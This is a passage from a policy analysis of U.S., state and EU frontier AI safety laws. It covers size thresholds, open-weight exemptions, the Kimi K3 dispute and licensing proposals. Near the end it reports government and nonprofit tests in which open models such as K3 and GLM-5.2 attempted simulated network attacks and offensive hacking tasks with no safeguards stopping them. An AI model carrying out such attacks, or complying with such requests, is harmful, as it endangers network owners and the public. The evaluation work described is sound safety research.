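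| | Which models count | Which companies count | When the test applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | New: more than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million. Fine-tuned from a covered model: at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Any developer of such a model | Cost at market prices when training or fine-tuning starts |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million; or distilled from such a model at a cost of over $5 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models | Cost at market prices when training starts; no time limit on the company total |
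| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer | Basic duties for all; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Revenue in the preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act | Same as the state laws | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Totals for the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month |

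The two cost tests used the market price of cloud computing rather than what the developer actually paid, so a company that owned its own chips couldn't avoid the rules by showing that it had trained a model cheaply. But New York counted only the final training run, so a developer could have spent $300 million on experiments and $90 million on the final run without producing a frontier model as the law defined it.

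Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the amended version dropped the $100 million cost test and the distillation clause and copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

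The state laws and the FRONTIER Act measure revenue over different periods, so their figures are hard to compare directly. Spread evenly over three years, the federal bill's $50 million in revenue is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure, and its $1 billion in AI spending is about $333 million a year. The federal middle tier could therefore include companies that spend heavily on AI but have far too little revenue to face full duties in California.

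### Four companies under each test

Consider four imaginary companies, with revenue and AI spending totaled over the past three years:

- An incumbent has earned $10 billion, most of it last year, and spent $15 billion on AI.
- A well-funded start-up has earned $20 million and spent $2 billion.
- A foreign laboratory that releases open-weight models has earned $200 million and spent $1.2 billion.
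- A small firm has spent $12 million on fine-tuning another company's frontier model.

Suppose that computing costs $100 million per 10^26 operations, and that each of the first three companies has spent $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. No larger company controls any of the four, and all have American customers.

| | Incumbent | Start-up | Foreign laboratory | Fine-tuning firm |
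|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Full duties | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Basic duties | Middle tier | Not covered |

The switch from cost to revenue helped the start-up and the foreign laboratory most. Both cost tests would have given them the same duties as the incumbent. Current state laws require them to publish a short report with each model and to report serious incidents, but not to have a safety framework.

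The FRONTIER Act would treat the start-up more leniently than the foreign laboratory, even though the start-up has spent two-thirds more on AI. The start-up meets the spending test twice over, but its total revenue over three years is below the $50 million floor. If it had earned $20 million in each of those years, its total would be $60 million and it would be in the middle tier. A laboratory that spends several years on research before it sells anything could stay below the floor for as long as its investors were willing to fund it.

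Some of the bill would still apply to the start-up. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have basic duties, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its model in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

None of the tests covers the fine-tuning firm, though for different reasons. SB 1047 would have covered it only if it met both a computing threshold and a cost threshold. The firm's $12 million is above the $10 million cost threshold but buys only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half of the 3 × 10^25 the bill required. If computing prices fell by 60 percent, the same money would buy enough operations for the firm to be covered. Below that threshold, its model would have counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have stayed responsible for it.

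Deleting the distillation clause from New York's RAISE Act did more for incumbents than for small firms. Under the original act, if the firm had used its $12 million to train a smaller model on the answers of a frontier model, the result would also have been a frontier model. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on such models in total, and the firm would have had to produce nine of them to reach that figure. The clause mainly affected small models made by large laboratories. An incumbent that distilled a compact model for $6 million would have had to treat it as a frontier model. Under the replacement law it apparently would not, unless training the compact model itself took more than 10^26 operations.

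The current laws count fine-tuning toward the 10^26 operations, which could worry firms that adapt other companies' models. In California and New York, a frontier developer must have used that much computing itself, so the $12 million firm is not covered. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act are less specific about whose computing counts, but the most natural reading gives the same result. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are covered.

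Ownership could change these results. The state laws add the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer or are under common control with it. A laboratory that earned nothing would still have full duties if it belonged to a conglomerate with $500 million in revenue. A minority investor without control would not count, however rich. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, but its definition refers only to control "through an intermediary", so a literal reading leaves out a direct parent company. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could easily correct it.

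### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, June 2025), sets out the main argument for tests based on the company. It proposes that frontier AI rules apply to the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, not to particular models or uses. One possible trigger is a company's annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an example.

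They argue that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers can now improve a model by letting it work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute. They also argue that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves, not from any single product. A laboratory might let thieves copy its model's weights, or use an unreleased model to run its own research without enough supervision. A rule that takes effect when a model is released would come too late for either problem. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole institutions for similar reasons.

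A spending test also helps answer the capture accusation. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can't plausibly claim that a safety plan would bankrupt it, and very few start-ups spend that much. The test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which a revenue test would miss.

The experts whom Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 were more skeptical of tests based on the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes their concerns that such tests could miss small developers of risky models and could cover "massive, established companies in other industries that are simply exploring" AI. A bank with $50 billion in annual revenue that trained one model above 10^26 operations would have full duties in California at once, because its revenue in the preceding year was already far above $500 million.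 Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have only basic duties until its AI spending reached $1 billion over three years. A spending test therefore addresses the concern about companies in other industries fairly well, but it doesn't address the concern about small developers.

Spending is harder to measure than revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company records it. The bill doesn't explain how to divide the cost of a data center that trains models at night and serves customers during the day. Because security and evaluation count toward the total, a laboratory just below $1 billion could cross the threshold by spending more on safety tests.

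The FRONTIER Act only partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan. A company can't be "large" or "very large" unless it is first a frontier developer, which means it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $15 billion on AI without training any single model of that size would have no duties as a developer. If the foreign laboratory in the example had trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations, it also would have met none of the four tests, whatever it earned or spent. The bill therefore keeps the weakness of compute thresholds and adds a second condition for the heavier duties.

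### How well computing power tracks danger

Compute thresholds have some practical advantages. Before training starts, a developer can estimate the number of operations and know whether the law will apply. No one has to wait for test results or agree on what makes a capability dangerous. Because the largest training runs cost so much, a high threshold leaves out most universities and small companies without an explicit exemption.

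The main technical objection is that the amount of computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. If better methods cut that amount by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in one year would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, well below the legal threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged this problem in its analysis of SB 53, and added that compute might not remain the best proxy for catastrophic risk. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a small model trained on a large model's answers can gain much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing.

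A fixed threshold therefore goes wrong in two ways. Cheaper chips let more developers cross it, including some whose models are no longer exceptional, while better methods let others build equally capable models without crossing it. Adding a revenue test reduces the first problem but makes the second slightly worse, because it exempts some developers above the threshold from the heavier duties and adds none below it.

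Newsom's experts recommended that legislators be able to change both the thresholds and what they measure. They pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which starts from a compute threshold but lets regulators consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of users. That flexibility lets regulators cover a small but dangerous model, but it also gives officials more discretion, which people who fear capture want to avoid.

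### How many models and companies are covered

In July 2026 only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law firm reports projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but doesn't name the analysts who made them. At that rate, the number would nearly double every year.

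These are counts of models, and one company can train several. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That number is plausible, but the article also says that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs and that no model meets it. This can't be right, because the leading models were already within a factor of ten of the threshold in June 2024. The estimate is best treated as a list of likely candidates.

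Better figures should be available soon. From January 2027 New York will require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements, and its regulator must publish a list of those that do. The list won't include companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so it will be of little help in counting the start-ups that have basic duties.

If the projections are roughly right, the compute threshold will filter out fewer companies each year, and the laws will rely more on the revenue and spending tests. By 2030, dozens of companies well behind the leaders could count as "frontier developers". Their duties under the state laws would be light, but opponents could truthfully say that laws written for a handful of giants had spread to ordinary developers.

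### Barriers, cliffs and gaps

The thresholds remove the entry barrier completely for most start-ups. A company that builds an app on someone else's model, or trains a small model of its own, has no duties as a frontier developer under any of these laws, so anyone who claims the laws would directly crush such companies has to explain how.

The companies that could realistically challenge the incumbents are in a different position, because they have to train frontier models. The state laws spare them most of the cost until they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would spare them less. Suppose its middle-tier duties cost $5 million a year. A start-up that had just passed both thresholds, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would pay $15 million over those three years. That is 30 percent of its revenue but only 1.5 percent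 of its AI spending. Since investors are paying for the research anyway, the share of AI spending is the better guide to whether the law would stop the company from competing.

Any threshold creates a cliff, because a company that earns one more dollar takes on a set of new duties. A start-up with $2 billion in AI spending and $49 million in revenue could put off signing a customer to stay in the lower tier. That would be strange for a company that needs revenue to justify its next funding round, and none of these laws has been in force long enough to show whether companies do this. The tiers make the cliff smaller, since a frontier developer already has some duties before it reaches the next tier. The FRONTIER Act would also give a newly large developer at least 90 days to publish its safety framework.

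The state laws have a different problem with timing. Because they use revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company that earned $400 million in 2026 would have only the basic duties throughout 2027, even if it earned $3 billion in 2027. AI companies sometimes grow that fast. The monthly test in the FRONTIER Act would cover such a company sooner.

The largest gap in size thresholds is that they can miss a dangerous model from a small or efficient developer. Under California's SB 53, a developer that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations doesn't even have to report a serious incident. Legislators acknowledged the gap in the bill's findings, which say that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

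How much this matters depends on which models become dangerous first. If the most expensive models are always the first to acquire a dangerous ability, rules for large companies would let regulators learn about it from those companies' tests before a small laboratory could reproduce it. But the warning helps only if somebody acts on it in time, and none of the size thresholds gives a regulator any power over the small laboratory once it catches up.

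### Thresholds that can only rise

Legislators have tried different ways of keeping the thresholds up to date. SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower the computing thresholds, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. SB 53 leaves all changes to the legislature, which will receive annual advice from the Department of Technology starting in 2027.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision and wait at least 180 days before an increase took effect.

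This one-way power protects small developers from an official who wants to expand the law. Anthropic had asked for the same restriction in SB 1047, a request that favored developers smaller than itself. The match doesn't prove that the company influenced the federal bill.

But the restriction conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary would have to set thresholds that include the developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise the threshold, because more harmless models would pass it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model would need less computing. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but would have to ask Congress to lower it.

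The power could also help incumbents. If the Under Secretary raised the spending threshold for the top tier from $10 billion to $20 billion, the incumbent in the example would drop to the middle tier and no longer need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. A company just above a threshold has a strong reason to lobby for an increase, while safety groups could at best keep the threshold where it was. The requirements for public comment and published reasons would make such a favor visible but wouldn't prevent it. People who expect companies to capture rules by weakening them should worry about this clause more than people who fear barriers to entry.

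### Why the accusation continued

No round of exemptions ended the accusations of regulatory capture. Wiener added the $100 million cost test to SB 1047, but Andreessen Horowitz called it largely meaningless. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, which included a $500 million revenue test, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He repeated the accusation in August 2026, a month after the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced its tiers.

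Some critics reasonably objected that a cost test would still cover some start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz funds. The revenue test mostly resolved that objection at the state level.

Others did not trust the exemptions to last. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* said that the bill didn't apply to anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, and that only another law could change this. He was right about the dollar figures, although some whistleblower rules and duties for operators of very large computing clusters applied regardless of them. A future legislature could have lowered the thresholds, but it could also have passed a new law without SB 1047. The fear that it would lower them is therefore a weak argument against a particular threshold, although a state may find it easier to expand an existing office and body of rules than to create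 new ones.

A third complaint concerns companies that the law doesn't cover but that depend on companies it does. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations asked legislators to make clear that a developer's duties under SB 53 end once an unrelated company has substantially modified its model. Without a clear rule, they argued, nobody would know who was accountable, and innovation would suffer. If a developer responded by restricting what others could do with its models, start-ups that build on them would lose out despite having no duties themselves. No size threshold can solve this problem, because the burden reaches start-ups through the developers that supply their models.

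Sacks later objected to an agency that would test and approve models, and that objection would presumably stand even if the agency dealt with only five companies. Exemptions also don't matter much to someone who mainly wants no state rules at all, and who talks about start-ups because voters like them better than they like investors.

The same three trade associations also criticized the thresholds from the opposite side. They complained that SB 53 ignored small developers of risky models, which was a reason to lower or abolish the revenue test. Raising a threshold to satisfy Andreessen Horowitz strengthens the associations' objection, while lowering it to satisfy the associations would burden the start-ups that the firm funds. Opponents who disagree about the right threshold can still vote against the same bill.

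## Open-weight models: exemptions and the dispute over Chinese competitors

Size thresholds determine which developers a safety law covers, but some of those developers may be unable to comply. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back or see what people do with them. A law that makes that kind of control a condition of release amounts to a ban on open weights, even if legislators never intended one.

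### Duties that depend on control

If a laboratory learns after release that its model helps people write malware, it can add a filter, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, or switch it off, provided the model runs only on its own servers. A laboratory that has published the weights can issue a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of these controls as permanent.

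*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration effectively forced two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market in June 2026 over security concerns. The models were offline for almost three weeks. *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*, which Engine wrote on behalf of start-ups, describes how this disrupted the organizations using them. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, which makes open models harder to govern but is also one reason businesses want them.

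For developers of open-weight models, the hardest duties are to monitor users, shut a model down, or guarantee that its safeguards will last. Duties that a developer can finish before release, such as testing a model and publishing the results, cause much less trouble. Incident reporting falls in between, because a developer has no usage records for copies on other people's computers and can report only the incidents it hears about.

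### How Europe came to exempt open models

In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that imposed binding duties on the makers of foundation models (large models that other companies build on), even if they released those models under an open-source license. Mistral, a Paris start-up that published the weights of its early models, fought these duties. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, lobbied against binding rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate products, not the models underneath them.

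In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that foundation-model developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had a start-up too, Aleph Alpha. The compromise negotiators reached in December kept binding rules but divided them into two tiers, with the heavier duties reserved for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Mistral's published models were well below that level at the time.

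On February 26, 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The same day, Mistral released its strongest model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act in Parliament, said the talk of European champions now looked like a front for lobbying influenced by big American companies. The deal showed that Mistral was less of an alternative to the incumbents than its supporters had claimed. But Mistral had good reasons of its own to oppose the rules, so the deal doesn't show that Microsoft directed the lobbying of the previous autumn.

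The Act attaches its exemption to a model and its license, so a company can't keep the benefit for models it decides to close. The license must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 exclude licenses that allow only research or that set extra conditions for companies with many users. The main duties now work as follows:

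| Duty | Closed model | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
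| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The EU AI Act's exemption for small open-weight developers mostly covers paperwork. Open-weight developers above the threshold have the same duties as closed companies, including some that are hard to carry out. For example, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but an open-weight developer can only stop distributing it.

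In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses and extend small firms' reliefs to somewhat larger firms. The Commission did not propose changing the 10^25 threshold or the open-source exemption.

### American laws without an exemption

President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to study open-weight models. In July 2024, the agency recommended against restricting them because it found too little evidence to justify doing so. It wanted officials to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It did not rule out future restrictions, and it recommended that the government keep gathering evidence and be ready to act. President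 Trump's July 2025 AI plan went further and encouraged open models.

Some members of Congress wanted to act sooner. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for the ENFORCE Act. Just Security pointed out that the bill could have effectively prohibited American developers from releasing open weights.

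The laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed define frontier models by training compute, as does the FRONTIER Act. None of the four makes an exception for open weights, so small open-weight developers escape the heavier duties only because of their size.

Legislators left out most of the duties that open-weight developers couldn't meet. California's SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty, and its cybersecurity provision covers only "unreleased" weights. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would again impose a duty these developers couldn't meet unless it covered only models the developer still controls.

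The American compute threshold may also exempt leading open models by accident. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 50 billion of them at a time, according to Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, or about 3 × 10^11 operations per token for K3. At that rate, Moonshot would have needed about 33 trillion tokens to reach Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations, and about 330 trillion to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

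Developers have commonly trained large models on tens of trillions of tokens, so K3 could easily be above the European threshold and below the American one. The estimate is rough and leaves out later training by trial and error. But if it is right, California's law placed no duties on the developer of what was then the strongest open model.

Enforcement is a separate problem. Dean Ball, whose proposal to regulate companies instead of models influenced the debate over thresholds, wondered whether California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office would try to make Moonshot comply with their rules. Mowshowitz expected neither to act for now. If that inaction continues, a strict rule on open weights would burden Meta or an American start-up but not their Chinese competitors.

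### The dispute over Kimi K3

American companies and officials had been arguing about Chinese models for more than a year before K3. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. The Internet Governance Project, in *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), interpreted this as a request to ban a competitor and compared it to the earlier campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. By June 2026, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American trade with them. According to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

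The question became more urgent when Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In the same article, David Sacks warned against controls driven by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture".

Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI plan, was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures. On July 17, the day after the release, he guessed on X that the administration would eventually realize its "best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open models. Agencies could issue warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, until banks and other regulated companies backed away. He wrote that the warnings "needn't be that well justified". onusoz (2026), an X user, reposted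 this with a sarcastic comment about "crony capitalist cartels".

Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture that would benefit his new employer. In a later post, Ball denied recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement" of Chinese models, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). He also argued that several federal departments had already signaled to regulated firms that they should avoid Chinese models by blocking their own employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, insulted Ball's intelligence but also pointed out that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek's models and had allowed waivers.

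Most of the post supports Ball's clarification. He said he would "assume" the administration would do something like this, and that he might be comfortable with open models as risky as K3. Before joining OpenAI, he had written in favor of open models, while warning that the most capable ones might one day become too dangerous to release. But he called the plan the government's best strategy and then explained how to carry it out, which sounds a lot like advice, so Sacks's question was fair. Ball also complained that open models discourage investment in AI, which is an argument about the profits of companies like OpenAI, though he would say the investment matters to the whole country.

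By July 22, Sacks and other critics were making the broader charge that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release such models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and notes that closed labs stood to benefit from greater scrutiny. OpenAI's spokesperson said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models. The company had not explained how that framework would treat open models.

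The administration was meanwhile considering an outright ban on advanced Chinese models. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, opposed restrictions and credited open-source software with creating a shared foundation for American engineers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it. OpenAI's signature is some evidence against the claim that it wanted the government to eliminate open competitors, although signing a letter requires little of a company and OpenAI still wanted a federal framework.

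Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the letter's most prominent holdout. On July 27, Amodei wrote on Anthropic's behalf that it had never advocated a ban. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He said such a restriction would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

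His argument also helps show which proposals best fit the capture charge. A ban on business use would remove a cheaper competitor while leaving the weights available to any criminal who could download them, so it fits the entry-barrier charge better than any state safety law does. But officials worried about China pushed for the ban, and the two companies that would have gained most publicly opposed it.

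Amodei instead wanted stricter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. All three could help Anthropic commercially, since chip limits and action on distillation would slow its Chinese rivals, and open models might do worse on safety tests. But the three measures are also more relevant to the dangers he describes than a ban would be. A White House official alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models, although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

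The letter's signatories had interests too. Forlini points out that more open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia. Replit sells a coding service based on other companies' models, so it would like cheaper ones. Its president, Michele Catasta, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

### What Washington did next

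The U.S. government had not banned Chinese open models by October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Members of Congress had proposed restricting government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. The Senate's defense bill would require a similar rule for the Defense Department. The bill names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other companies, and also covers models that others fine-tune or distill from theirs.

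These bills would affect some American start-ups more than they affect Moonshot. A small company that had fine-tuned K3 for its product would have to replace the model or give up federal customers. A company that sells to both banks and government agencies might drop Chinese models altogether, much as Ball predicted. Agencies have ordinary security reasons to be careful about what they run, but a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

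Anthropic said in October that new technical defenses had reduced the reasoning text that rivals could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. Sacks suggested that such defenses made government action less urgent. But in November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

The same month, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial advantage. This timing is weak evidence of motive. A more capable open model takes more customers from closed labs and can also do more harm, so sincere and cynical labs would both become more worried at the same moment. How the labs treat American open models would be better evidence.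 A lab that raised the alarm about K3 but ignored an equally capable American model would look protectionist. Amodei's testing proposal at least applies to both Chinese and American models.

### How far behind open models are

The case for restrictions depends partly on how soon open models match the best closed ones. The gap varies with what researchers measure. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on a broad index of capabilities. Its *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily.

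AISI's measurements suggest that the cybersecurity gap between closed and open-weight models narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in July 2026. Defenders have roughly that long to fix the weaknesses a new closed model can exploit before people can run a similar model without supervision.

K3 was well short of the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 real software flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did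 not stop it from trying.

Weak safeguards are common among open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Both results are hard to reconcile with the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, which cites research finding no evidence that open models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones.

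The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more. The July letter asserted that it helps defenders more and makes safeguards easier to develop. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where making a vaccine for a new virus takes far longer than releasing the virus. Mowshowitz considers open weights unsafe, but he estimated only a 10 percent chance that people would regret K3's release and about a 2 percent chance that it was a serious mistake. He worried much more about an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, and he expected one by the end of the year unless China intervened.

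### Competition and the safety gap

An exemption for open weights can protect competition and still leave a safety gap. Some of the best evidence on prices comes from AISI, which has no products to sell. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* cites a larger estimate, that switching to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70 percent and saved customers $25 billion. The firm invests in companies that would benefit, and the estimate presumably depends on open models being good enough for the work.

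The Open Source Initiative warns that without open models, start-ups would depend on a few companies that could set prices as they liked. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. Both arguments are strong against a ban on open weights but much weaker against a safety test that applies only to the most capable models.

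Europe's exemption from paperwork therefore seems sensible, because it saves small open-weight developers some money and the public loses little protection. Exempting highly capable models from pre-release tests would be harder to defend, because testing a model after its release is too late to prevent the release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring all models, including Chinese ones, to pass such tests to gain access to the American market. This treats competitors more fairly than a rule based on nationality, although a company that doesn't need that market could still publish its weights.

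Even a single test might not affect open and closed models equally. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, a realistic test would have to measure what the model can do without them. A closed model with the same abilities could pass because its developer monitors users and blocks dangerous requests. Above some level of capability, the test would effectively ban open weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones, but the United States then had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

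Exempting open models may not end the accusation. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz complained that people still accused one bill of "killing open source" even though it put no restrictions on open models in practice. He also admitted that he had not yet read the bill.

Better evidence could narrow the dispute. Incident reports would help show whether attackers use open models for tasks that closed ones would have refused, which is the marginal risk the Commerce Department wanted to measure in 2024. If most organizations can fix newly discovered weaknesses within six months, the delay before open models catch up helps protect them from cyberattacks. Economists could study the effect on competition by checking whether closed labs cut their prices when a strong open model appears, and whether they raise them for customers who aren't allowed to use it. Researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio are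 working on training methods that might make open weights safer. If users couldn't easily restore a dangerous ability that a developer had removed, an open model could pass the same test as a closed one, and there would be less reason to exempt it.

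## Disclosure, audits and licensing: how strong a rule can be

A safety test before release protects the public only if someone can block a model that fails. Licensing would give a government agency that power, and senators seriously discussed it in 2023. Two years later, California and New York had settled for laws that mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Licensing returned in a December 2026 Senate bill that would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model.

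### The licensing proposals of 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the license away from a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. He added that the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source developers.

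That September, the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, listed licensing first in a short framework for legislation. Companies would register with an independent oversight body if they built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or if their AI had high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

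The senators proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture of the oversight body's staff. But Marc Andreessen and other critics objected that the license itself would protect incumbents. That objection to the proposal was reasonable, because even honest officials can administer a rule that few newcomers can afford to satisfy. The framework also gave no compute, cost or revenue threshold, so a start-up could not have known whether it would need a license.

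The charge of regulatory capture may have helped to end the idea of licensing, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Congress didn't pass lighter AI safety bills in those years either. Wiener turned down advocates who wanted licenses in SB 1047, so even the strongest state bill of 2024 didn't include licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider change, in which the federal government grew more worried about overregulation while a consensus began to form around safety frameworks that companies write and publish.

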